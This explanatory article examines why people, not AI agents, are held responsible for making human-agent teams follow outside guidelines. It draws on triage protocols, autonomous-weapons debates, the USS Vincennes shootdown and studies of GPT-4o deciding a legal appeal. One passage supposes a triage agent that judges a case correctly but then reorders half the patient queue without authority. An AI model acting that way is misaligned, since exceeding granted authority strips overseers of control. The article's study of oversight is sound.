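# Normative control in human-agent teams: why people, not agents, are held responsible for following guidelines

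## Normative control and the argument for holding people responsible

Normative control is a person's power to make a team of people and AI systems follow rules set by an outside authority. For example, a doctor on a hospital ward might work through a queue of pandemic patients with an agent, an AI system that decides or acts with some independence. More patients need intensive care than there are beds, so a national triage protocol sets priority based on how ill and how fit patients are, and whether they caught the virus on duty as healthcare workers. The agent proposes a place for each patient or, if the hospital has arranged the work that way, places some patients itself. In practice, the doctor has to make sure the placements follow the protocol, even though the agent can hold the whole protocol in memory and doesn't get tired.

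In a few sentences of a long article on measuring human control over AI, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) of the Dutch research institute TNO explain why people, not agents, are held responsible for following guidelines. They give two arguments, and one can hold even if the other fails.

The doctor and the agent form a human-agent team, which is one or more people and one or more agents working on a shared task. The protocol is a guideline, which here means any explicit norm that comes from outside the team, such as a law, a professional protocol, a military rule of engagement or a company policy. The issuing authority sets the guideline and may also judge whether the team has followed it.

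### Subjective, normative and moral control

Van den Bosch and colleagues describe control as a process in which a person gets the result they want even though circumstances keep changing in ways that would otherwise have prevented it. Someone who leads a team that includes agents wants several results at once, and the article distinguishes three.

Subjective control is the control a person feels they have over the team. It decreases when the doctor has no time to review a proposal before it takes effect, or when the agent does something very different from what the doctor understood the instructions to be. Researchers measure it by asking people after a session how it went. The feeling can be wrong, and the article explicitly distinguishes it from actual control.

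Normative control is the power to make the team follow the guideline as the issuing authority requires, whatever the doctor privately thinks of it.

Moral control is a person's power to make the team act in line with that person's own moral values. It matters most in cases the guideline doesn't settle. Suppose the protocol favours younger patients over older ones and fitter patients over less fit ones, and the last bed must go either to a fit old man or to an unfit young one. The protocol doesn't determine who gets the bed, so the doctor decides by personal conviction. The doctor has moral control if they have managed to get the agent to settle such cases the same way, for example through instructions given in advance. A doctor who thinks the protocol unjust but still gets the team to follow it exercises normative control at the expense of moral control.

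Van den Bosch and colleagues do not claim that the three cover the whole subject. They consider only the person who leads the team while it is working, though they accept that designers and managers shape control long before a shift begins. Control in their sense requires that the person be able to avert violations and accept responsibility for what the team decides, but not that the person approve every decision.

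The phrase "normative control" has another use that is easily confused with this one. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, reports that Nguyen and colleagues (2026) contrast it with causal control, the bare technical ability to intervene in a system. They use "normative control" to mean intervention that is informed, justified and made by a competent authority. "Normative" there describes the quality of the intervention, whereas for Van den Bosch and colleagues it refers to the norms the person steers by. A doctor who breaks protocol by overruling the agent on good medical grounds exercises normative control only in the sense Cao reports. A clerk who has the override password and a copy of the protocol, but no authority to use either, has normative control only in Van den Bosch and colleagues' sense. The question of who should see that guidelines are followed is about the power to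 secure adherence, that is, agreement between the team's decisions and the guideline.

### The argument in premises

Why does the job go to people? Van den Bosch and colleagues point to the imprecision of guideline terms and to the need for someone to answer for the team. Set out step by step, the reasoning has a competence strand:

1. Guidelines contain terms whose wording does not settle when they apply.
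2. Whoever sees that a team follows a guideline must therefore judge, in context, whether a given action meets it.
3. People can make this judgement and agents cannot.
4. So a person should be responsible for seeing that the team follows the guideline.

It also has an accountability strand:

5. Someone must answer for what the team does.
6. Only a legal person can answer in the required way. (A legal person is a human being or an organisation that can hold legal duties, be sued and be punished.)
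7. People are legal persons and robots are not.
8. So a person should be responsible for seeing that the team follows the guideline.

The two strands reach the same conclusion from different premises. If an agent could read context as well as any senior doctor, premise 3 would be false and the competence strand would fail. The accountability strand would be unaffected, because nobody could sue the agent however capable it was. Giving agents legal personality, as legislatures have done for companies, would weaken the accountability strand but not the competence strand. People who agree that the doctor should be responsible may therefore do so for unrelated reasons, and they will disagree as soon as the technology or the law changes.

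Premise 1's claim of imprecision is easy to accept. It can be unclear when an opponent's act counts as hostile, or when a treatment is proportional to its risks. In triage, keeping a severely ill patient out of intensive care may violate the protocol because it withholds essential care, but admitting a moderately ill patient may also violate it, because someone sicker may arrive within the hour and find the bed taken. Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance in such cases "partly a subjective matter", and they needed an expert to decide before their experiment which placements would count as following the guidelines.

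The argument depends much more on premise 3, which has much less support. The article says humans are "believed, unlike AI, to be capable of judging the context", but it does not say who believes this and cites no source. A page later, it claims instead that people are better than machines at telling whether a guideline applies, though they sometimes find it very hard themselves. This comparative claim is more plausible but also more open to refutation, since anyone can test who is better at a particular task with a particular guideline, and the answer may differ between this year's agent and next year's. The competence strand of the argument therefore rests on an empirical claim that could stop being true as agents change. Premise 7 could also stop being true, but it is a fact about the law, and laws on legal personality change slowly.

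The accountability strand also has a gap. Premises 5 to 7 support only the conclusion that some legal person must answer for the team, and the hospital is a legal person. Holding the doctor responsible as the team's leader requires a further reason. It might be that the doctor is best placed to prevent a violation, which brings competence back into the argument, or that certain wrongs warrant punishing an individual.

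To check whether a doctor who has responsibility also has control, Van den Bosch and colleagues propose that a representative of the issuing authority, such as a supervisor or a domain expert, compare the team's decisions with the guideline. Agreement is evidence of normative control, but they call it a "weak measure" because a team may follow the norms by coincidence. For example, an agent whose built-in behavior happens to match the protocol will comply with it even if the doctor never looks at the screen. They later soften this judgment, saying that systematic and sustained agreement generally does demonstrate control, especially if other evidence supports it, such as the person's own explanations. The measure can also underestimate control. Participants in their triage simulation followed the guidelines in only about half of their decisions, which the researchers attribute to a shortage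 of beds that they had deliberately built in.

### Tracking, tracing and three roles for people

These grounds come from the dispute over autonomous weapons rather than from medicine, and in particular from the demand for meaningful human control. This broader and much disputed requirement is that people keep enough control over an autonomous system to remain responsible for it. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, put the phrase at the centre of the diplomatic debate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, identify three objections behind the demand. The first is that robots cannot draw the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as the one between a civilian and a combatant. The second is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide over life and death. The third is that when a machine commits what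 would be a war crime, there may be nobody to blame. The first objection already contains the competence strand, and the third contains the accountability strand.

The slogan "meaningful human control" lacked a theory of which control is meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built one from the philosophy of free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. If an autonomous system is treated as part of the mechanism through which people act, both requirements become necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

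The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system must be one that would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different, so a record of correct behaviour is not enough. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by relying on the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A triage agent could have the same fault if it placed patients correctly all month by relying on something that merely correlated with severity in that month's intake.

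The reasons a system should track may belong to designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than to the person at the controls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for example, want a self-driving car to follow the traffic rules as set by public authority, and possibly not a driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. This is close to normative control, where the reasons to track are those of the authority that issued the rules. Van den Bosch and colleagues, however, quote the tracking condition under moral control, where the reasons are the team leader's own.

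Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know exactly how limited it is but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No one is in control, because no one meets both conditions.

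Under the theory, responsibility can also trace back to earlier actions. A pilot can do little when a collision avoidance system takes over in a split-second emergency, but had a duty beforehand to check, or have others check, whether the system would let a pilot do what a pilot ought to do. The designers had a duty to make such checking possible. If the pilot did everything that could be expected and the system was at fault, the designers are responsible. Similarly, part of a doctor's normative control on the ward is settled before the first patient arrives, when someone finds out whether the agent can be overruled and what it does with borderline cases.

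In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the duties that control is supposed to fulfill and reserve three roles for people.

The fail-safe actor prevents a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. This is the competence strand applied to soldiers, but Amoroso and Tamburrini give a stronger version of it. Machines make different mistakes from people. In tests designed to provoke errors, image recognition systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which no soldier would do. So even if a weapon outperformed soldiers on average, it might not do so in every situation, and some of its worst errors might be ones that a person would have caught. For the same reason, the doctor would still be useful even if premise 3, as stated above, no longer held. An agent may apply the protocol better than most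 doctors and still make an error that any doctor could spot. But the doctor may miss it, since Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that people trust machines too readily, especially when their only job is to override a decision the machine has already made.

The accountability attractor secures the conditions under which someone can be criminally responsible. International criminal law punishes only those who acted with intent or knowledge. A commander who released a weapon into a confused battlefield can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and so can the engineers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed it. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this worry is manageable, since a conscientious commander will use such weapons only where the conditions for permissible harm are met, and a commander who uses them where those conditions are not met is responsible. Amoroso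 and Tamburrini answer that the commander would need a reliable prediction of what the weapon will do in fast and cluttered situations where nobody can make one. They also reject the suggestion that the state could pay for the damage instead, because payment repairs harm without condemning the crime, and crimes, in the words of the Nuremberg Tribunal, "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". This gives the accountability strand the kind of reason it lacked for holding an individual responsible and not only the organisation, but the reason concerns crimes, and most departures from a triage protocol are not crimes.

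The moral agency enactor ensures that decisions about a person's life, bodily integrity or property are made by a moral agent, a being that can act from moral reasons, and not by an artefact. This requirement is based on human dignity. Burri objects that neither a lion hunting its prey nor a robot executing its program is disrespectful. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this argument reduces a decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate.

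Van den Bosch and colleagues' argument closely matches the first two roles but not the third. Their introduction mentions the view that moral decisions require a virtue or character that AI lacks, but they don't use it in their argument about guidelines. Anyone who wants people to stay responsible regardless of what agents learn to do or how the law treats them would need a view like this. It would apply to a decision about the last intensive care bed, which is close enough to a matter of life and death.

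### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that if people are assigned responsibility for following guidelines, a human can be held accountable for the team's actions. This conclusion involves two different concepts, responsibility and accountability.

In this argument, responsibility is the task of seeing to it that the team follows the guideline. The doctor has this task from the start of the shift, before anything has gone right or wrong. (The word can also be used retrospectively, to mean that an outcome is someone's fault.) Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. Liability is a narrower, legal term for exposure to a claim for compensation or to a penalty. These three need not all fall to the same party. Suppose a patient dies at home after the team has refused her a bed.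 The medical director asks the doctor to account for the refusal, while the family's lawyer writes to the hospital, which may have to pay under a rule that applies whether or not anyone was at fault.

Different kinds of responsibility also require different amounts of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that tort liability (the duty to compensate for a civil wrong) and strict liability (which does not depend on fault) can attach to someone with fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming someone who lacks these is unfair, and a court may refuse to do it. The accountability strand therefore has an unstated condition. A doctor can be named as responsible without being able to influence the agent, but needs real normative control to be held responsible for anything more serious than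 compensation.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) describes how, when that condition fails, the person nearest the system takes the blame for failures that a whole organisation produced. This position is called the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car built to absorb the impact of a crash. Citing Sterz and colleagues (2024), Longo says human oversight is only nominal unless the supervisor has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A doctor with forty seconds per patient and a single confidence score on the screen may have self-control and fitting intentions, but little power to change the outcome and little access to the relevant knowledge.

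Longo goes further and objects to tying responsibility to control at all. Longo argues that the usual frameworks assume someone who can always intervene knowingly and with a full picture of the situation, which nobody in a disaster can do. Longo would instead ask whether people can generally recognise the reasons that matter in their role, respond to them, and answer for themselves in reviews over time. The criticism is not quite fair to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whom Longo cites for the demanding picture, because their theory allows control to rest with a designer or legislator far from the scene. It better fits the accountability strand in the ward, which holds one doctor responsible on one shift and doesn't specify what the hospital must provide in return.

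## The USS Vincennes: applying an imprecise rule of engagement

Van den Bosch and colleagues illustrate the imprecision of guidelines by asking when someone in a war can conclude that an opponent's act is hostile. On 3 July 1988, Captain William Rogers of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, had a few minutes to decide whether an aircraft flying towards his ship was hostile. The aircraft did not respond to warnings. He judged it hostile and fired two missiles. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all of the roughly 290 people on board died.

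The people on the Vincennes judged wrongly even though the ship's computers held the right data. This complicates the argument that people should do the judging when guidelines are imprecise.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

The unclassified part of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2005 Standing Rules of Engagement defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other designated people and property. It defines hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force against any of these. Either one entitles a commander to use force in self-defence. Commanders are to decide whether force is imminent from all the facts and circumstances known to them at the time, and "imminent" need not mean immediate.

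A crew can usually observe a hostile act, such as someone shooting at them, but identifying hostile intent takes much more judgement. A commander has to decide what counts as a "threat" when an aircraft has only come nearer, how soon an attack must be to count as "imminent", and which of "all the facts and circumstances" matter and how much. The definition also doesn't specify how probable the attack must be, and a commander who waits to be certain may not be until a missile has been launched.

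Crews in 1988 worked under an earlier set of rules. A redacted release of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) omits nearly all of their text, but it includes one sentence making it the commanding officer's primary responsibility to defend the ship from attack or the threat of imminent attack. In the same document, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained that commanders had received revised rules after an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, and that these stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. The issuing authority had deliberately shifted the emphasis from "attack" to "the threat of imminent attack", which is harder to apply.

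Rogers's crew applied both terms that morning before the airliner took off. Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter, which was a hostile act under any interpretation. The Vincennes and another American ship then closed in at high speed. Two of the boats turned towards them, and the officers took this as a sign of hostile intent. They asked for permission to open fire and got it. Their interpretation was reasonable after the shots at the helicopter, but the boats could have turned towards the approaching warships for other reasons.

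### What the system recorded and what the crew believed

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combined radar, display and weapon-control system. Aegis tracked aircraft and displayed data while people decided what to do, so it was not acting as an agent here. It also recorded everything second by second, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare the tapes with what the officers had told their captain.

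| | Ship's data tapes | Reports to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily since take-off | Descending rapidly |
| Transponder | Civil code | Military code that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside the 20-mile-wide civil airway | Off its route and in an attack profile |

The airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civil aircraft share, at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. Aegis detected it at once, 47 nautical miles away. About three minutes later the crew believed it was a fighter, because an operator had briefly seen the military code and announced an F-14, a type that Iran had just moved to Bandar Abbas. The airliner never sent that code. The operator's equipment was still set to its original range, over the airfield, and may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the contact might be commercial,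 but nobody else in the control room disputed the identification.

When the aircraft was 28 miles out, Rogers told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. His superior agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Warnings on both the military and the international distress frequencies brought no answer. Rogers still held his fire at 20 miles because his crew had detected no electronic emissions that would confirm the aircraft was a fighter.

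The altitudes reported to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer who relayed this data began calling out that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own screen would have shown it climbing. Rogers's adviser on air defence passed the report on as fact without checking the same figures on his own console. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report. He turned the key at 06:54:05, according to a fuller release by the US Department of Defense, and the missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

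General George Crist, who headed the command responsible for the region, counted seven minutes and five seconds between detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of the aircraft for about four of those minutes, and Crist estimated that he really had less than one minute to decide. Rogers spent most of the time dealing with the gunboats and a gun that had stopped working, while the ship heeled in a hard turn at 30 knots.

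The medical officers whom Fogarty called in suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the reason a trained man read a rising altitude as a falling one. Under stress, a person may reject data that do not fit what they expect. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend, and a silent F-14 coming straight at the ship fitted that expectation.

### The right rule applied to the wrong facts

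Crist and Crowe both concluded that Rogers had acted correctly given the information he had. The rule depends on what a commander knows, so a commander who has good reason to believe there is an attack follows the rule even if there is none. In the view of the authority that issued the guideline, the crew did not break it when they killed some 290 civilians.

The two men disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one item would have settled the issue, since an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". Rogers had already held fire once because some information was missing, so he might have done so again, which supports Crist's view. If Crowe is right, the rule looks worse,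 because an airliner that climbed normally in its airway and sent a civil code could do almost nothing to show it was harmless except answer the radio or turn round.

Nobody aboard was short of legal personality, yet the investigation ended without a sanction against any of them. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air defence adviser for failing to check what he told the captain. Crowe objected that the adviser was not culpable, and that a letter meant to be private could hardly serve its purpose amid so much publicity. The Secretary of Defense ordered its withdrawal. Crowe assigned the principal responsibility to Iran, for starting the fight at sea and letting an airliner fly into it, while the Iranian government has maintained that the Americans acted recklessly and unlawfully. In 1996 the two states settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, and the United States agreed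 to pay the victims' families. A state answered for the crew. (In other accidents, such as the Uber crash in Tempe, the blame has landed on an operator.)

The machine's record also mattered for accountability, because without the tapes the crew's sincere but mistaken testimony would have been much harder to correct. In the first official account, Crowe said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its usual corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared this account with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted it on every point.

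Aegis's ability to measure altitude does not show that it should have made the decision, because hostile intent is not a measurement. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was "still a matter for human judgment". Even with every number right, someone had to decide whether a late and silent aircraft from a partly military airfield, heading for a ship in the middle of a gunfight, was a threat. When the aircraft was 28 miles away, Rogers announced that he intended to fire at 20. A machine carrying out that intention would have fired at 20 miles, but Rogers hesitated. His hesitation is the sort of attention to context that people are credited with in the competence strand, though it gave the airliner only another minute or two.

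The case weakens the flat claim that people can judge context. To apply a guideline, people must establish the facts and then decide whether they fit its terms. The crew failed mainly at the first step, which the machine had done well, and that failure led to a bad decision. Part of the remedy was better team design. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended finding a way to display whether a contact was ascending or descending. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, says an operator may react differently to a display that reads "95 percent likely to be the enemy" than to one that reads "5 percent likely not to be", though the two are the same estimate.

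### Four ways for a guideline to be imprecise

"Imprecision" covers several different problems, and it makes a difference which of them a team is facing.

A term such as "imminent" can have borderline cases. Many attacks fall somewhere between one planned for next year, which is clearly not imminent, and an aircraft releasing a missile, and no exact minute marks where "imminent" begins. The authority that issues a rule can remove the borderline cases by setting a numerical cutoff, if it accepts that the cutoff will be somewhat arbitrary.

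A number helps less with evaluative terms such as "proportional", because applying them means weighing one good against another. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) take an example from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and there may be families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach or enter it to aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. The principles of war require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and keep collateral damage in proportion to the military objective. Van Diggelen and colleagues find that these principles offer little guidance here. Part of the difficulty is that the soldiers don't know who is inside, but even if they did, they would still have to decide how much risk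 to take on themselves to spare any civilians.

A guideline can also have gaps. Less than a month before the Vincennes fired, another American warship challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot acknowledged the challenge, turned as instructed and nearly hit another civilian aircraft. Whoever designed the practice of warning off aircraft had apparently not provided for pilots who could not safely obey.

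Finally, two guidelines, or two clauses of one guideline, can conflict even when each is clear, as in the case of the fit older patient and the unfit younger one.

Not knowing the facts is a different problem from having an imprecise rule. If Rogers had known that the aircraft was an airliner on its usual route, he would have had no trouble interpreting "hostile intent". The imprecision that mattered was in how much evidence he needed before he could treat the aircraft as an attacker. The example of the hostile act therefore supports the first ground less strongly than it seems to, because much of the difficulty comes from uncertainty about the facts and would remain even if the guideline were perfectly worded.

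### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, defines in advance what counts as compliance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves that judgment to whoever applies it. Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they catch some cases they should not and miss others they should catch. Standards can fit each case better if the person or body applying them judges well.

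Hostile intent is a standard, but the American forces in the Gulf had also adopted a rule. Their internal directives required crews to identify "all" tracks originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". A very simple computer could apply that rule without error, because it requires no judgement. But the rule also covered every airliner that left Bandar Abbas, where the timetable for that Sunday listed ten civilian flights. The US Department of Defense recorded that Crist had the directive corrected after the shooting. Imprecision is therefore to some extent a choice. The issuing authority can reduce the need for judgement by writing rules, but it must then accept that the rules will be wrong in some cases.

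Another reason to leave some rules imprecise in war is that an enemy who knows the criterion for a civilian aircraft can meet it as a disguise. Crowe remarked that an attacker would probably prefer to fly inside a civil corridor if that confused the target, and might send a civil code or none. This matters much less on a hospital ward, because patients rarely try to defeat a triage protocol.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that even a careful drafter could not remove all imprecision from a rule. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. General words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding area of doubt, which Hart called the open texture of rules. Rules have this open texture, he argued, because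 the people who make them cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Adding definitions helps only so far, because definitions also consist of general words.

Open texture supports the first premise of the competence strand better than a few examples of vague terms can, because any guideline, however precise it looks today, may turn out to be imprecise when an unexpected case arises. But the conclusion is limited, because most cases fall in the core, where the guideline clearly applies. If a doctor and an agent sort a hundred patients and the protocol settles ninety of them, open texture is a reason to want someone to judge the other ten and to recognise which ten they are.

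### Why must the judge be a person?

When a guideline is too imprecise to settle a case, something else has to settle it. A person could do so, but a committee, a coin toss or an agent would also produce a decision. The argument that a person must decide therefore requires a further premise that rules out the agent.

The premise could be that people make these decisions better than agents do, which researchers have begun to test with language models. It could also be that only people have the authority to make them. Whoever decides a case the guideline leaves open in effect adds to the guideline, and perhaps only those whom the issuing authority has empowered may do that. This is a good reason to stop an agent from deciding on its own initiative, but a weak reason to exclude agents altogether, because the authority could empower one.

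A third possibility is that the decision has to be somebody's own. This becomes more interesting when there is no correct answer.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that such cases are common. The paper challenges the tracking condition, which seems to presuppose that weighing the relevant human reasons will settle how the options compare. Often the reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. Kozlovski uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would decide the matter, but for most people in this position it would not.

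Kozlovski's own example is an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages or bad conditions. The officer has to weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. A designer could score every factor and have a computer add up the scores, but the result would have a precision that the reasons lack. Kozlovski makes this objection to a proposal by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio to rank reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour. Restricting a system to good reasons or setting moral boundaries on what it may do doesn't solve the problem either, because the remaining good reasons may still not settle the choice.

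If Kozlovski is right, the competence strand is weaker in cases where no answer is better than the others, because a person's skill at reading context gives no advantage in making the final choice. The choice between the fit older patient and the unfit younger one may be such a case. Skill would still help a person recognize these cases and rule out the bad options.

A person might add commitment. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that someone who faces options of this kind can commit to one of them and thereby create a new reason for it. If only people can do this, they have a role that no improvement in an agent's accuracy would take away. The idea is attractive for choosing a career but less so for allocating the last intensive care bed, because a national protocol exists partly to stop a patient's chances from depending on which doctor is on duty.

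Kozlovski worries mainly about responsibility. Suppose an agent recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, and the doctor agrees. The doctor must be able to explain this to B. Saying that A is younger is not enough if other factors favoured B and the reasons overall did not settle the choice. One suggestion in the literature is that the agent should make no recommendation in such cases, but if they are as common as Kozlovski believes, the agent would have little to do. Designers could instead build in a way to resolve these cases, and the doctor would then need to know what trade-offs it contained.

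There are at least two objections to the argument. First, some philosophers hold that in apparently open cases one option really is better and we merely cannot tell which. If so, competence would still matter. Second, a defender of tracking could reply that a system can respond to reasons even when they don't single out one option. An agent that discards every option the reasons exclude and draws lots among the rest would have acted differently had the reasons been different, as tracking requires. Kozlovski nearly grants this for blame, since it mainly matters there that nobody acted on clearly bad reasons. The doctor could even tell patient B truthfully that the case was open and the hospital drew lots, though B may not like this explanation.

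### The imprecision of "meaningful human control"

Van den Bosch and colleagues support their claim that guideline terms are inherently imprecise by citing Crootof's (2016) *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, a law article about the imprecision of that one phrase. One state may take it to mean that a person must approve every action of a weapon, another that a person must be able to veto its actions, and a third that the original programming is enough control. Attempts to define the phrase introduce new terms that are also disputed, such as "sufficient information" or "proper training". The article is good evidence about one political principle but only indirect evidence about triage protocols. Crootof does mention that older law is also imprecise. Campaigners argued that the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons already covered anti-personnel mines, and the United States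 replied that mines which deactivate themselves are not unlawful as such.

Crootof also thinks the imprecision has some benefits. States can agree on a vague principle first and work out its content later, and a flexible term can adapt to technology that nobody foresaw. So not every imprecise term is a defect that a person has to fix on the spot. Sometimes the issuing authority has left a question open because its members could not agree, and a commander or an agent who settles it is making a decision that belongs to the authority.

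But Crootof's "interpretive floor" requires that no reading of the phrase weaken the existing duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm and take feasible precautions. In Crootof's view, some proposals fail this test. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked for full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a means of calling off the attack. Hardly any projectile meets the last condition, and a guided missile may endanger fewer civilians than a piloted bomber. Rogers had less than a minute to decide and a false picture of the sky, so he would have failed the first two conditions even though people made every decision on his ship.

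The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, are still stuck on this wording. The experts' group has used "meaningful human control", while the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons uses "appropriate human judgment". The experts' drafts of 2024 and 2025 tried to combine the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The terms are not interchangeable, since Rogers certainly exercised judgement but it is doubtful how much control he had. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, published in April, Holland Michel (2026) wrote that after more than a dozen years of talks the odds of common measures any time soon were "slim to none", and put much of the blame on the word "meaningful". He would replace it with "mindful", meaning that the user must be attentive and actually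 deliberate. States can next settle on a phrase at the convention's review conference in November 2026.

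## Language models as judges: can an agent apply a guideline in context?

Van den Bosch and colleagues give no evidence for their second ground, that people can judge context and AI cannot. Legal scholars have gathered a good deal of evidence on this question, because judges, like staff on a hospital ward or a warship, must decide whether a general text covers a particular case. Researchers now give such cases to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare their answers with people's.

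"Judging context" covers three separate abilities. Suppose a retired nurse catches the virus while volunteering at a vaccination centre and arrives on the ward. The agent has to know that the guideline gives priority to healthcare workers infected on duty. It has to judge whether that clause fits a volunteer who no longer holds a post. Then it has to act on the judgement, by moving her up the queue or leaving her where she is, without exceeding its authority. An agent could recite the protocol perfectly and still misjudge the nurse's case, or it could judge her case correctly and then reorder half the queue without authority.

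### A war crimes appeal, decided by judges and by GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, an experiment designed by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn that 31 US federal judges had already completed. It was a simulated appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges read the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion, then decided whether the lower court had ruled correctly.

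The experiment used four versions of one case, varying whether the defendant was portrayed as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent. Precedent is supposed to affect the outcome of an appeal and sympathy for the defendant is not, so a perfect follower of rules would decide according to precedent, regardless of how the defendant was portrayed.

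Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment made decisions similar to GPT-4o's.

Posner and Saran then tried to get GPT-4o to decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, but its responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They report this in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary they generated with the language model Claude and lightly edited.

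The 31 judges were split across four versions of one unusual case, about eight per version, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain. The finding about GPT-4o is firmer, but the model is now old.

### Did the model follow the rule better, or miss when to bend it?

GPT-4o seems to have done the job better, because it applied the law it was given, while the judges let their sympathy for the defendant affect them even though it was irrelevant. Hardly anyone would want a doctor following a triage protocol to let a patient's likeability affect the decision in the same way.

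Posner and Saran, by contrast, hold that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, 2025, *I'll Be the Judge of That!*). They also argue that, unless students are better judges than professionals, a model that decides like a student must be a worse judge than the professionals.

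This argument from the students is weaker than it looks, because experienced judges may be better than students at many things, such as managing a trial or spotting a lying witness, and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. Sympathy is also an odd test of whether people can judge context. When Van den Bosch and colleagues say that people can judge context, they mean that people can tell whether an act is hostile or a treatment proportional, which are questions about whether the guideline's own terms apply. The experiment instead tested whether people respond to a fact that the law requires them to ignore, and they did.

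Whether a judgement is good here depends on what the issuing authority wants. Some authorities expect the people who apply their rules to soften them in hard cases, while others write rules to prevent this. A doctor who bends the protocol because following it would be cruel to a patient may be doing the right thing, but in Van den Bosch and colleagues' terms this is moral control, and it gives up some normative control. So a finding that people bend rules and models don't does little to support the claim that people should ensure that rules are followed, and if anything suggests that machines should.

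Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge, describes an option that the experiment did not allow. If the law compels her to create a bad precedent, she says, she will do it, but she may add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result or urge the higher court to reconsider. A triage agent could do something similar if its designers gave it a way to flag a placement that follows the protocol but looks perverse. It would still have to notice the problem, and the experiments give some reason to doubt that it would.

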